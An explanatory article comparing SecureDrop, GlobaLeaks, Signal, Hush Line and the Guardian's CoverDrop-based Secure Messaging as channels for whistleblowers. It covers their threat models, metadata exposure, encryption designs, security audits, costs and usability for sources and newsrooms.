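# SecureDrop compared with GlobaLeaks, Signal and newer whistleblower tip lines

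## What does a whistleblower channel have to hide, and from whom?

SecureDrop is a free, open-source system that anonymous sources use to send messages and documents to newsrooms. The Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF), a US non-profit, maintains it. Several other channels do some of the same work: GlobaLeaks, a comparable system used by journalists, public agencies and companies; Signal, a general-purpose messaging app; Hush Line, a lightweight web tip line; and Secure Messaging, a feature of the Guardian's news app. A tip line is any advertised channel for sending information to a newsroom, lawyer or organisation, so an ordinary email address counts. In *The Rise of Digital Whistleblowing Platforms*, an article for the Global Investigative Journalism Network, Philip Di Salvo, who studied 21 whistleblowing platforms in 15 countries, traces the modern form to WikiLeaks and its encrypted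 submission system.

All five channels encrypt what a source sends. They differ mainly in their threat models, which specify the attackers a system should resist, what those attackers can do, and which assumptions the system relies on. Much of the published advice on choosing a channel comes from FPF, which has an interest in SecureDrop, although its staff also recommend Signal to many sources.

### First contact

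In January 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, wanted to send information to the documentary filmmaker Laura Poitras but had no safe way to do it. On 11 January he emailed Micah Lee, a technologist at FPF and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, from an anonymous address. *You received a leak, now what?*, a 2026 training deck by Pyrgiotis and Weber, reproduces the email. Snowden could not find Poitras's encryption key, the published code he needed to encrypt a message that only she could read. Later that month he had a key, but he still wanted Lee to post its fingerprint (a short string that identifies a key) on Twitter, in case someone had swapped in a different one.

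Few people with something to report would go to that trouble, or know how. First contact, when a source reaches a journalist or lawyer who does not yet know them and the two have not agreed on a safe channel, is the hardest moment to protect. Myers (2025) takes Snowden's approach to Poitras and to Glenn Greenwald, then at the Guardian, as the model case in *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop*, a lecture he gave in a personal capacity after about four years on the SecureDrop team. A political insider can meet a reporter for coffee without raising suspicion, because such people talk to reporters all the time. A contractor or a junior official does not have that cover. They look up a newspaper's tips page and send an email, or they message a reporter on Signal, and their safety then depends on the reporter's records as well as the reporter's character.

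Those records can be exposed without the reporter betraying anyone. A court can subpoena the reporter to testify, and police can search the reporter with a warrant. Investigators can also bypass the reporter and get call and text logs from the phone company, or similar records from the email provider. Myers concludes that the journalist should, if possible, never learn who the source is, because a journalist who doesn't know the name can't be forced to reveal it.

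U4's *Overview of whistleblowing software*, a 2020 briefing that Transparency International prepared for anti-corruption agencies, separates confidential systems, where only the recipient knows the source's identity, from anonymous ones, where nobody does. Confidentiality is better when the source may later have to testify, and many whistleblower laws protect only people who give their names. The briefing favours anonymity where the law is weak and the threat to the source is high.

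Myers also points out that the problem is easier because only the source needs to hide. A newsroom can publish its keys as widely as it likes, and the source can send their own key with the first message. A well-advertised tip line therefore removes much of the difficulty Snowden had in finding and checking a key, but it still has to keep the source's identity out of everyone's records.

### Content, correspondents and the fact of contact

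A channel can keep a message secret without keeping the source safe. It has three separate things to protect: what the message contains, who is talking to whom, and the fact that any contact took place.

End-to-end encryption protects the content of a message. Only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt it, so the server between them cannot read it. Signal works this way, and so does email encrypted with PGP, the older tool that Snowden wanted Poitras's key for.

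Encrypting a message's content does not hide the correspondents, because the message needs an address to arrive. Metadata is information about a communication other than its content, such as who contacted whom and when. Files can carry metadata too, such as the author's name. If an engineer sends a reporter an email encrypted with PGP, the email provider cannot read the body, but it can read both addresses and the subject line, which PGP leaves unencrypted, as Freedom of the Press Foundation warns in its guidance to newsrooms on tip pages. The two addresses alone may be enough to identify a leaker.

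The usual remedy is Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address by relaying traffic through several computers in turn, so that no single relay knows both where the traffic began and where it is going. An onion service is a site reachable only through Tor. When a source visits one, its operator does not learn the source's internet address, and the source's internet provider does not learn which site they visited. GlobaLeaks explains that an online message, unlike a posted letter with no sender's name, can be traced to the device that sent it unless something hides the address.

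Hiding that any contact happened is even harder, and Tor alone isn't enough. An internet provider can't tell what a Tor user is doing but can tell that they are using Tor. Freedom of the Press Foundation notes that this may attract attention on a network, or in a country, where few other people use Tor.

The receiving system can also reveal that a source has made contact. Myers considers a tip system that stores each source's data on its server, encrypted so that no outsider could ever read it. One more encrypted record reveals nothing on a service with millions of users, but a newsroom's system might have one or two users a day, all of them by definition whistleblowers trying to reach a journalist. Anyone who notices a new record there can guess, without breaking the encryption, that a leak is under way.

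The size of the anonymity set matters in all these cases. The set is the group of people who could, on the available evidence, be the source, and each piece of metadata an investigator obtains can shrink it. Pyrgiotis and Weber describe an inquiry by New Zealand's Ministry of Education into how a Budget report reached a journalist at Radio New Zealand. The investigator interviewed more than 40 people, including staff who had opened the report on the ministry's document-sharing system, received it as an email attachment or printed it. The investigator also asked the journalist which file format and version he had seen. The journalist and the broadcaster declined to discuss it. An answer could have narrowed the search from everyone who had handled the report to those who had handled that version. The inquiry, which cost $20,000, failed to find the source. Pyrgiotis and Weber credit the silence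 about the file format, rather than any software, with protecting the source.

### Who might be looking

An employer has the fewest suspects to consider, because it often knows who had access to the leaked material. It can typically see activity on its own devices, accounts and networks, and it may have logs of who opened which file. It normally sees much less of what an employee does on a personal phone over a home connection. For that reason, Freedom of the Press Foundation puts avoiding workplace devices, accounts and networks first among the precautions it wants on every tip page. The same guidance suggests asking how much time, money and legal power an investigator has. A local restaurant is unlikely to pursue a leak very far, but a large, litigious company might.

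An internet provider knows its customer's name and which websites that customer visits. Most news sites now use encryption that generally prevents the provider from seeing which page someone reads, so a visit to nytimes.com/tips looks like any other visit to the newspaper's site. A separate address such as tips.nytimes.com would show the provider that the reader had gone looking for the tips section. Providers rarely have a reason of their own to investigate a source, but they can be made to hand over their records.

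Police and other state bodies can compel that handover. In May 2013 the Associated Press disclosed that the US Justice Department had secretly obtained two months of call records for twenty of the AP's phone lines. Freedom of the Press Foundation (2013) described the seizure as part of an escalating leak investigation. Call records list the numbers at each end of a call, but not what was said.

How much the state gets this way depends on what a company has kept. In March 2026 a US grand jury subpoenaed Signal about 37 phone numbers, requesting only the dates and times when each account was created and last connected. Signal took this as a sign that investigators now understand how little it can supply. Pyrgiotis and Weber warn that if a government forced Signal to analyse traffic as it passed, the internet addresses and temporary keys that the service handles could help to map who talks to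 whom. Keeping few records is therefore good protection against later demands for data, but weaker protection against an order to start monitoring.

Someone who seizes a device can get around encryption, because messages have to be readable at both ends. In January 2026 the FBI raided the home of Hannah Natanson, a Washington Post reporter whose Signal contacts included, by Pyrgiotis and Weber's account, at least 1,169 current and former federal employees. The FBI could not extract data from her iPhone, which was in Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts many of the phone's functions to resist attack. But it did get into her MacBook. Agents noticed that she had set her Signal messages to disappear, so they photographed and filmed the conversations on the screen, capturing at least the display names and pictures of some sources. A source's phone poses similar risks. For example, Freedom of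 the Press Foundation mentions that if a newsroom's phone number is saved in the contacts, the phone may copy it to a cloud service.

The U4 briefing adds people closer to the channel, using a threat model that the researcher Uddholm drew up in 2016. A server's administrator can log visitors' addresses. The recipient can expose a source, either carelessly or on purpose. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, who was leaking classified US documents, confided in Adrian Lamo, a former hacker, over encrypted chat, and Lamo gave her identity to the authorities. Encryption cannot prevent such a betrayal, which is the strongest argument for hiding the source's identity from the recipient too. A fake whistleblower can also send malicious files to try to reach the newsroom's records of genuine sources, so a tip line has to guard against its own users.

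### Where the five channels came from

SecureDrop began as DeadDrop, a program that the transparency activist Aaron Swartz wrote in 2011. According to SecureDrop's *History and credits*, the New Yorker launched the first working version, called Strongbox, in May 2013. Swartz had died by then, and Snowden had first emailed Lee four months earlier. Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) took over the project that October and renamed it SecureDrop. In its announcement, FPF (2013) said it believed this was the strongest such system ever offered to media outlets. That is a maker's opinion of its own product, and FPF also conceded that no security system is impenetrable.

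GlobaLeaks is an older project than SecureDrop, and its origins are more complicated. Work began in December 2010, and the developers announced a first prototype in September 2011. The Hermes Center for Transparency and Digital Human Rights, an Italian civil rights group, wrote in EDRi's *Member in the Spotlight* (2018) that it grew out of the GlobaLeaks project and formally registered in 2012. Hermes Center's *ANNOUNCE*, an early announcement, also described the group as a non-profit created to manage GlobaLeaks and related projects. Accounts of GlobaLeaks' history often credit it to Hermes, and the U4 briefing has Hermes launching it in 2012, which can't be quite right because the project came first.

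Development has since moved to WhistleblowingOlutions, an Italian social enterprise founded in 2016 to put the project on a sound financial footing, according to GlobaLeaks' *About us*. It shares at least one central figure with Hermes, Giovanni Pellerano. He presented the software under the Hermes name in Pellerano (2018), in *Stories of Open-Source, Whistleblowing and Anti-Corruption*, and is listed as a Whistleblowing Solutions author in *How to set-up an initiative to provide online whistleblowing platforms*, a manual by Ferro, Pellerano and Fraschini. Whistleblowing Solutions therefore looks like Hermes' successor in practice, but it is unclear whether Hermes has any ownership or formal control.

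Reports sent through SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks usually go to an organization other than the software's developer. A source is therefore trusting that newsroom, agency or company more than the developer. This matters especially for GlobaLeaks, whose stated uses include corporate compliance, where the recipient may be the source's own employer.

Signal first appeared under that name in 2014 and is now backed by the non-profit Signal Foundation. Its makers designed it for private conversation in general, without features specifically for leaks. Hush Line is made by Science & Design, a small US non-profit, and Tor Project's *Whistleblowing with Onion Services* lists it beside SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks. The Guardian launched Secure Messaging in June 2025, after developing it with computer scientists at the University of Cambridge. It is based on a design called CoverDrop, which hides a source's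 messages among the ordinary traffic of people reading the news.

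## How do SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks protect a source, and what do they cost to use?

SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks both let a source file a report through a website without giving a name, and come back later for replies. SecureDrop's developers set almost every step in advance for both the source and the newsroom, while GlobaLeaks' developers leave many of the same decisions to the organisation running the site. This difference in who decides explains most of the differences in protection and cost.

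### A SecureDrop submission, step by step

The source opens the newsroom's SecureDrop, an onion service, in Tor Browser. The browser connects through Tor and discards the session when the user quits. Myers encourages sources, if they can, to connect from a café or library and to run Tails, a version of Linux that also discards each session.

The site gives the source a passphrase of seven random words, which serves as both username and password. Nobody can reset it. The software draws each word from a list of about 7,000, so the number of possible passphrases is

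7,000^7 ≈ 8.2 × 10^26,

or 7 × log₂(7,000) ≈ 89 bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. A random password of letters and digits would have to be 15 characters long to match it. At a trillion guesses a second, an attacker would take about 13 million years on average to find the right one.

The realistic danger is that someone finds a passphrase the source has written down. SecureDrop's developers want sources to memorise the passphrase and destroy any written copy. According to SecureDrop's *Threat Model*, someone who finds it can read any replies the source has not deleted and write to the journalist in the source's name. They can also show that the source visited the site, but not that the source submitted anything.

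When the source sends a message or file, the server encrypts it with the newsroom's public key before writing it to disk. The private key is on a different machine. Newsrooms run the server themselves, ideally in their own office, so that investigators have to serve the newsroom with a warrant and can't get the data from a data centre without the newsroom knowing.

A journalist checks for new submissions over Tor, from a laptop running Tails, and downloads the encrypted files. They carry the files by hand to the secure viewing station, a second laptop that holds the private key and is air-gapped, meaning it never connects to any network. A malicious PDF might still run on that laptop, but it couldn't send anything to its author, even a signal that someone had opened it. If the journalist replies, the source logs in again with the seven words to read the answer.

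Moving files between laptops is slow, and the Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) has been replacing that routine with the SecureDrop Workstation, a single laptop running Qubes OS. This operating system divides the computer into isolated compartments, so a journalist can open a suspicious file in one without exposing the others. FPF says the Workstation left its pilot stage in 2024. In 2026 FPF announced the Inbox, a complete rewrite of the program journalists use to read submissions. The Inbox adds message search and resumable downloads, and synchronises faster over slow Tor connections. FPF has also started integrating Dangerzone, a tool that sanitises documents.

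The Workstation replaces physical separation with software isolation, so a serious enough flaw in Qubes could let malware out of its compartment and onto a networked machine. That risk is probably worth taking for most newsrooms, because people tend to cut corners on a procedure as tedious as physical separation.

### What a compromised server can read

SecureDrop's published threat model still refers to version 0.3, although the software had reached version 2.10.0 by its sixth security audit. The model's outline still matches the design Myers described in 2025, but a separate document covers the SecureDrop Workstation.

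SecureDrop's threat model assumes that the source has genuine copies of Tor Browser and Tails, has reached the real SecureDrop site, follows the instructions, and is using a computer free of malware. It also assumes that the newsroom wants to protect its sources and will resist demands to identify them, and that Tor works as intended. A newcomer could break several of these assumptions without noticing. For example, SecureDrop's list of possible attacks includes a source using an employer's device, and the countermeasure is advice in a guide for sources.

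The developers' documents also differ slightly on what stays on the source's computer. Myers told his audience that a visit leaves no trace, but according to the threat model, a forensic examination can show that someone used Tor Browser, though normally not which sites they visited. Evidence of Tor use could draw attention to a source whose colleagues don't use it.

SecureDrop's main weakness is that it is not end-to-end encrypted. Tor protects a message on its way to the server, and the server encrypts it for storage, but the server handles readable text before encrypting it. An intruder who controls the server can therefore see passphrases as sources log in, and messages and files as they arrive. Readable submissions may stay in the server's memory for up to 24 hours. Older submissions on the disk remain safe because the private key is stored elsewhere. However, an intruder who has captured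 a source's passphrase can also decrypt the journalist's stored replies to that source.

Tor limits the damage from a compromised server because it hides visitors' locations from the server. In October 2017 FPF's engineers found a vulnerability that had been in SecureDrop for three years. The Intercept's *Why We Reinstalled SecureDrop* (2017) reported that exploitation was highly unlikely and that the flaw would not have revealed sources' internet addresses, but the news site still shut down its old servers.

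### The SecureDrop Protocol and WEBCAT

Encrypting each message in the source's browser would protect it before it reaches the server, but this requires JavaScript, the language of programs that run inside web pages. SecureDrop asks sources to turn JavaScript off as a basic precaution. The server would also supply the encryption program, so a hacked server could send a version that leaks everything the source types.

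FPF has been working on both problems. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) describes an end-to-end encrypted design by a team from FPF and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university. One aim is to let newsrooms rent cloud servers instead of keeping their own, since a cloud company under legal pressure would have only encrypted messages to give up.

The design has to let a source who stores nothing collect replies. This rules out Signal's protocol, which needs each device to keep records between messages. The design also has to hide how busy the tip line is. Myers explains why it would be unsafe for the server to let every visitor download all its messages and try to decrypt each one. Sources would find their own replies, but a stranger could count the messages, and an intelligence agency could copy them every day and wait for a quantum computer that could break the encryption.

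In the new protocol, the server instead gives every visitor the same number of encrypted clues, say 500. A source with a reply waiting can decrypt one of them, which contains what they need to fetch the message. Other visitors can't decrypt any. The server makes new clues for each request, so repeated visits don't reveal whether messages are coming in.

Berra and colleagues used Tamarin, an automated prover, to check whether an attacker could defeat the protocol by intercepting, replaying or recombining messages, assuming the encryption itself was unbreakable. They also used game-based proofs, which define an attack precisely and show that anyone who could carry it out could also break the underlying cryptography. Their encryption combines conventional and quantum-resistant methods. The results cover only the protocol, so a programming error or an infected laptop could still expose a source.

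WEBCAT, a Firefox extension from Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF), is meant to protect users if a server is hacked. According to FPF's *Help SecureDrop test WEBCAT Alpha*, it verifies where a site's code came from before the browser runs it. In mid-2026 its download page, FPF's *WEBCAT*, labelled it experimental and showed 32 users. Its user guide, WEBCAT's *For users*, lists it as known not to work on Tor Browser, the only browser SecureDrop sources are supposed to use.

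Deployment has not got far. In late 2025 Freedom of the Press Foundation described both projects as "further out on the horizon", and in July 2026 Berra and colleagues wrote only that the foundation planned to deploy the protocol, with integration work beginning that year. A Tor Project fundraising page lists the next-generation server among the things donations would support. For now, a source should assume that a newsroom's SecureDrop server can read what they send.

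### What GlobaLeaks leaves to the operator

GlobaLeaks lets sources connect through Tor Browser or an ordinary browser, unless an administrator requires Tor. Its *Threat model* classes users as "anonymous" if they connect through Tor Browser, take care to protect their identity and have not told the recipients who they are. Users who connect through an ordinary browser are "confidential". Their connection still hides the content of the report, but third parties may log their internet address. Someone watching the traffic can also use its pattern to tell whistleblowers from recipients, and GlobaLeaks has no defence of its own against this. The site shows users which status they have.

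GlobaLeaks' developers describe connections as encrypted "end-to-end with the GlobaLeaks platform". The platform is one of the ends, so this is not end-to-end encryption in the usual sense. According to GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol*, the server creates the keys and encrypts each report after receiving it. Each report has its own key, and the server stores a copy of that key for each person entitled to read the report, locked with a secret derived from that person's password. The server unlocks the keys when someone opens a report.

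This looks weaker than SecureDrop against an intruder who stays on the server for a while. On a SecureDrop server, the intruder sees new submissions but can't decrypt old ones, while on a GlobaLeaks server they could presumably also read an old report as soon as a recipient logged in to look at it. An option called key escrow also gives an administrator a key that can open other users' accounts. GlobaLeaks recommends it in case users forget their passwords, but advises against it where only the recipients should be able to read reports.

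GlobaLeaks gives the whistleblower a 16-digit receipt instead of seven words. The developers chose this format because it resembles a phone number and is easy to hide among other numbers. There are 10^16 possible receipts, or about 53 bits, which is some 80 billion times fewer than SecureDrop's possible passphrases. To compensate, the developers made deriving the key from a receipt take about a second of computation and 128 megabytes of memory. At that rate, a million computers would need roughly 160 years on average to unlock one whistleblower's key. This protection is ample for most workplace reports, but it leaves much less margin than SecureDrop's does against a state that has copied the database.

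Several other defaults also suit an organisation that has to investigate what it receives:

- GlobaLeaks deletes reports after 90 days unless the operator changes the setting. The developers consider that long enough for an investigation, and a smaller archive is less valuable to a thief.
- It leaves file metadata in place, because an author's name or a creation date may be part of the evidence. A careless source can therefore identify themselves to the recipient, who has to clean the file before passing it on.
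- It does not require an air gap. GlobaLeaks' *Application security* highly recommends opening attachments on an offline machine, but the software also includes a viewer for common file types, meant for low-risk projects or sources whom the recipient has already checked.

A newsroom can often use a document without knowing who sent it. A company's audit office or a public agency may have to open a formal case, question people and protect the complainant from retaliation, which is easier when it knows the complainant's name. GlobaLeaks' developers distinguish an anonymous tip-off, which the recipient may follow up, from a formal report by a named person, which the recipient must follow up. The software lets a whistleblower start anonymously and reveal their identity later. The developers also accept the use of ordinary browsers in lower-risk settings because Tor deters some people from reporting.

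Even so, the GlobaLeaks developers' example settings for corporate compliance have the whistleblower use Tor, as they do for a media outlet. An employer that sends staff to its GlobaLeaks site through an ordinary browser offers less protection than the developers suggest. The threat model also assumes that recipients act in good faith, which is a bigger assumption when they work for the source's employer.

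### What the audits found

Outside firms have examined SecureDrop and GlobaLeaks repeatedly since 2013. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation, SecureDrop's sixth audit, by 7ASecurity, found one medium-severity and two low-severity vulnerabilities, all of which the developers fixed in version 2.10.0. X41 D-Sec reviewed SecureDrop's new Inbox in February 2026. Its report, *Code Audit of SecureDrop Electron Application* (2026), lists one medium-severity and three low-severity issues, which two consultants found in 16 person-days of work. When the report was published, the developers had fixed one of the four issues and partly fixed another.

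The issue counts for GlobaLeaks are higher. Grönke and Bointon (2022), in *Penetration Test Report*, listed 26 issues, of which ten were rated elevated, eight moderate and eight low. None was rated high or critical. Some could have affected a source directly. Error reports sent by email could include what a user had submitted, and changes in the page title left a record of activity in the browser's history. The developers removed the error-reporting feature.

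In June 2026 the security firm ISGroup reviewed GlobaLeaks' code with the help of large language models. GlobaLeaks (2026) announced that the review, together with reports from users and contributors, had uncovered 29 confirmed vulnerabilities. GlobaLeaks' developer sponsored the review, which ISGroup published as *What Can an Attacker Find With an LLM?* (2026).

These totals are a poor basis for ranking the two systems because the audits differed in scope and used different severity scales. X41 looked at a single program, while Grönke and Bointon covered the server, the web interface and the traces left on a whistleblower's device. An AI-assisted search also tends to find more flaws than a few weeks of manual reading does, and might well do so in SecureDrop. But GlobaLeaks does have more features and settings, and so more places for mistakes. Several of the 2022 findings concerned powers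 that administrators should not have had, such as downloading the site's private encryption keys.

### Money, staff and patience

Freedom of the Press Foundation has published first-year estimates for newsrooms choosing a tip line. The options it covers include OnionShare, a program that turns a computer into an anonymous drop box over Tor, and Proton Mail, an encrypted email service.

| Tip line | First-year cost | Expertise needed | FPF's verdict |
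|---|---|---|---|
| SecureDrop | $3,000 to $5,000 | Expert | Exceptional security and extensive anonymity protection; best for larger organisations with IT staff |
| GlobaLeaks | Varies | High | Moderate security and anonymity, depending on configuration |
| Smartphone with Signal | $500 to $1,000 | Low | Top-notch security, less protection for anonymity |
| Mac mini with OnionShare | $850 to $900 | Moderate | Maximises sources' anonymity on a budget |
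| Proton Mail | $0 | Low | Highly secure, with no technical protection for anonymity |

FPF is rating its own product here. It says GlobaLeaks is slightly more exposed to advanced malware because it doesn't require an air gap, and that criticism is consistent with GlobaLeaks' own documentation. FPF also credits GlobaLeaks with needing only one always-on computer, letting several organisations share a site, and being popular with newsrooms outside the English-speaking world.

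FPF's figure for SecureDrop probably understates the real cost because it covers only the hardware, which consists of two servers, a firewall and a dedicated laptop. The newsroom also needs a secure room and someone who can administer Linux, and over a few years that person's time is likely to cost far more than the hardware.

Evidence on usability is older and more limited. In 2016 the Tow Center, a journalism research centre at Columbia University, published a study based on interviews with twelve journalists and three technical administrators at ten organisations. It describes guided installation and a narrow set of prescribed practices, meant to prevent errors. The interviews long predate the Workstation, and none of the fifteen people was interviewed as a source. FPF's own user research has also focused more on journalists than on sources. In an undated interview with OpenNews, Nina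 Alter appealed for more journalists, especially newsroom staff, to test the software.

The source's side of SecureDrop has been criticized more than it has been tested. *Snitches Get Stitches*, a 2020 paper, doubted that novices could manage SecureDrop at all. *SecureDrop review* (2025), a critique on the forum LessWrong, suggests that SecureDrop's security advice may be overkill for the median whistleblower. Myers replies that SecureDrop is "clunky" rather than difficult, because it does one thing and makes people do it in a rigid way. He has a point about the individual steps, since most people can install Tor Browser and copy down seven words. But the source also has to know that SecureDrop exists, choose it over email, and keep logging in to look for a reply, because the journalist has no other way to reach them. There doesn't appear to be a recent trial with first-time sources, which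 would help to settle the matter.

*CoverDrop* (2022), which proposes a competing design, provides the best evidence on what sources do. It draws on two workshops with journalists and IT staff at British news organisations, and concludes that sources generally make first contact by insecure means and move to something like SecureDrop only afterwards, when it may be too late. A newsroom that spends $5,000 on a SecureDrop can therefore still first hear from a source by ordinary email.

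## What do Signal, Hush Line and the Guardian's Secure Messaging do differently?

Sources can use Signal, Hush Line and the Guardian's Secure Messaging without Tor Browser, so these tools are more likely than SecureDrop to receive a source's first message. They differ in what the source gives up for that convenience.

### Signal

Signal encrypts messages and calls end to end and keeps very little information about its users. A 2025 subpoena covered 37 phone numbers, and Signal (2026) made it public in March, after the American Civil Liberties Union won a change to the accompanying gag order. Seven of the numbers had no account, and Signal held nothing relevant on another 24, so it supplied data on only six. Signal's *Government Requests* lists eight such demands since 2016. In the latest, from October 2026, prosecutors asked about four numbers. Only one had an account, and Signal handed over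 the time it was created and the date it last connected, according to the anoni.net community's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026).

Even those two facts could help an investigator who already has a shortlist of suspects and their phone numbers. An account opened three days before a leak would stand out, while one used for years to talk to family would reveal much less.

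Signal's encryption itself is very strong. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had written computer-checked proofs for libsignal, the code that implements Signal's protocol. The article's fuller Chinese edition, *Signal 協定一對一對話的機器檢查證明與美國大陪審團傳票* (2026), explains that the proofs assume an attacker who controls the network and the servers. As a test, the researchers put two old bugs back into the code, and the agents proved both versions insecure. The proofs cover one-to-one chats but not group chats, the server software or key generation.

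The main risk for a source using Signal is being identified. Registration requires a phone number, which a phone company can usually connect to a name. Freedom of the Press Foundation (FPF) therefore advises newsrooms to warn sources that Signal is "not designed to facilitate complete anonymity". FPF's *Locking down Signal* adds that the app doesn't protect against surveillance of live metadata, and that users should assume other Signal users can identify them.

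A source can message a journalist on Signal without revealing their phone number if they first create a username and set the app to show their number to nobody. Someone who already has the number may still see it. The account is also still registered to that number, so Signal can look it up by number if a court orders it to. By default, calls can connect the two phones directly, which may show each person the other's internet address, unless the user chooses to relay all calls through Signal's servers.

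Usernames help newsrooms too, because a source no longer has to save the tip line's number in their contacts. But a username is easier to lose than a phone number. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal account safety* warns that an account appears to lapse after 120 days without use, and that anyone can then claim its username. If a newsroom changes its username, anyone can claim the old one after about a week.

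The Intercept lost control of its tip line's username in some such way. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Lessons from The Intercept's Signal tipline username breach* describes an impostor who offered the username to lawmakers and federal officials roughly 100 times in April and May alone. The Intercept's tips page still listed it. End-to-end encryption did not protect a source who wrote to that account, because the impostor received the message.

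Disappearing messages reduce a different risk, which comes from the copies on each phone. Either person can set a timer, typically between 30 seconds and four weeks, after which the app deletes new messages at both ends. Older messages stay until someone deletes them by hand. The timer can't stop anyone from photographing the screen, as the FBI did with Hannah Natanson's laptop.

Other parts of the phone may keep copies of messages. 404 Media's *FBI Extracts Suspect's Deleted Signal Messages Saved in iPhone Notification Database* reported that the FBI had recovered incoming messages from a defendant's iPhone after Signal was removed, because the phone had stored their text to display notifications. Apple has since fixed the problem, according to 404 Media's *Apple Fixes Bug That Let FBI Extract Deleted Signal Messages*. Signal can leave names and message text out of notifications, which would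 presumably have kept them out of the notification database.

Signal was the clear favourite among digital channels for the five Guardian editors and reporters whom Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues interviewed for *CoverDrop White Paper* (2025). They valued its disappearing messages and trusted the organisation behind it, and they often asked sources who had arrived through SecureDrop to move to Signal. *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (2025) notes that practitioners and cryptographers often call Signal the gold standard of secure messaging. The main complaint concerns first contact. Tobitt (2026) points out in *Guardian source messaging tech bringing in 'much higher quality' of tips* that an adversary may be able to tell that a Signal user is in touch with a journalist, even without reading the messages.

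### Why SecureDrop could not borrow Signal's protocol

Signal has strong end-to-end encryption and SecureDrop has none. To try combining the two, one of Myers's predecessors on FPF's SecureDrop team built a prototype that ran Signal's protocol inside SecureDrop.

Signal's protocol has two parts. The first lets two people agree on a key when one of them is offline. The second, the double ratchet, changes the key with every message and discards the old ones, so someone who steals the current key can't read earlier messages. Signal has since strengthened both parts against quantum computers.

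A ratchet requires both devices to store the current keys and some records of the conversation, and to update them as messages arrive. Cryptographers call this stored information state. A phone app can keep it easily, but a SecureDrop source comes back with only seven words and would have no keys to continue the conversation.

FPF also looked into storing the state on the server, encrypted with the source's passphrase, but every new record would have revealed a source's arrival. The developers gave up on the idea and began designing their own protocol, in which sources "remain stateless", as Berra and colleagues put it. Signal's protocol is designed for two people who both have somewhere safe to keep their keys, and many first-time sources don't.

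### Hush Line

Hush Line uses a web form instead of an app. The recipient, who may be a journalist, a lawyer or a business, opens an account and publishes the form's address. The source fills in the form in any common browser and needs no account. Psst, a whistleblower support organisation, has built its digital safe on Hush Line's software.

In January 2026, Privacy Guides' *Hush Line review* called Hush Line an accessible platform and made the case for tools like it. Signal and encrypted email require a frightened source to install an app or open an account before they can say anything, and a mistake in doing so can expose them. SecureDrop avoids this problem, but it is expensive for a small newsroom, and a source who wants to send three sentences doesn't need its capacity for large files.

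How much protection Hush Line gives depends on what the source and the recipient do. According to Science & Design's *Hush Line Threat Model*, the recipient is supposed to add a public PGP key to the account. Hush Line then encrypts messages so that only the recipient can read them. If the recipient hasn't added a key, an intruder who obtains the server's database key can read them too. The form shows whether encryption is on, so the source can check before typing anything sensitive.

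The source's main choice is whether to use Tor. If they use an ordinary browser, their internet provider or employer's network can see their internet address and the domain they are visiting. As with tips.nytimes.com, the domain shows that the visitor was looking for a tip line. Science & Design strips internet addresses from its own access logs and doesn't store timestamps, but it can't control the logs that others keep. Tor hides the domain from the provider and the employer's network, but it requires the software that Hush Line was supposed to make unnecessary.

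Science & Design's threat model for Hush Line doesn't specify whether the source's browser or the server encrypts messages. If the browser does, the source has to trust JavaScript from the server, the same problem that has held up end-to-end encryption in SecureDrop. If the source turned JavaScript off, either the form would fail or it would send readable text for the server to encrypt. If the server always encrypts the messages, Hush Line shares SecureDrop's weakness against an intruder on the server.

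The threat model also doesn't describe a way for recipients to reply. Unless Hush Line offers one, a source who wants an answer has to include contact details in the message. A Signal username would be better for this than an email address, though the Signal account is still tied to a phone number.

Finally, a source who uses the hosted service must trust both Science & Design and the recipient. In its threat model, the company assumes that it runs the server honestly and resists demands to identify sources, though it also says it must comply with legitimate legal requests. It tries to hold little that it could hand over, and most of what it holds is about recipients, such as their usernames, forwarding addresses and public keys.

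### How Secure Messaging hides a message

The Guardian's Secure Messaging is meant to hide the fact that a source is contacting a journalist. Daniel Hugenroth of Cambridge, who helped design the underlying CoverDrop system, said in Session's *Interview with CoverDrop author Dan* that the aim was to keep sources from drawing suspicion as the only Tor user at their company. Someone reading the Guardian on their phone is much less conspicuous.

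CoverDrop relies on cover traffic, which consists of dummy messages that many users send so that a real one does not stand out. Every installed copy of the Guardian's app takes part. Hugenroth and colleagues describe the version that the newspaper first deployed in April 2025, in which a message travels as follows:

1. The source opens Secure Messaging from the app's menu, memorises a passphrase and chooses a journalist or a desk. The app compresses the message and pads it to 512 bytes, which typically leaves room for a little over 800 characters.
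2. The app attaches a public key for replies and encrypts the message so that only the chosen journalist can read it. It then adds a second layer that only the Guardian's own server, the CoverNode, can remove. The result replaces one of eight dummy messages waiting in a queue on the phone.
3. Whenever any reader leaves the Guardian app, the app waits for a random time, typically ten minutes on average, and sends the first two messages in its queue. Real messages and dummies have the same length, and nobody watching the network can tell them apart.
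4. The CoverNode, which sits in the Guardian's offices, removes the outer layer and throws the dummies away. It shuffles the real messages and publishes them in a batch of fixed size, which it tops up with dummies of its own.
5. Each journalist's app downloads the whole batch and tries to decrypt everything in it. It succeeds only with messages meant for that journalist.

Replies travel back through the CoverNode in much the same way, and every reader's phone downloads them all.

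The white paper includes a worked example with between 500,000 and 5 million daily users, each of whom opens the app twice a day. They would send 85,000 to 850,000 messages an hour, of which only 50 to 100 would be real. The Guardian said in September 2025 that its app had a million daily users. On the same assumptions they would send

1,000,000 × 2 × 2 / 24 ≈ 167,000

messages an hour. Someone who intercepted every one of them would learn only that the senders read the Guardian.

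All this makes conversation slow. Tobitt reports a delay of up to an hour, but a reply could take longer because the app fetches new batches at most once every 24 hours, according to the white paper. Secure Messaging also doesn't carry files, partly to limit abuse, and it deletes messages after 14 days. After a few exchanges, the journalist usually suggests Signal or a phone call, or SecureDrop for documents. The Guardian's SecureDrop is also slow, because reporters don't have direct access and a small technical team relays the messages, but the delay matters less for a one-off delivery.

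CoverDrop also has to do without Signal's ratchet. The app can store state, but with delays like these, agreeing on new keys could take days, and the source would have to keep unlocking the app to complete the process. Instead, each journalist's software makes a new key every day and deletes it after two weeks. Someone who stole a journalist's keys could not use them to decrypt traffic recorded much more than two weeks earlier.

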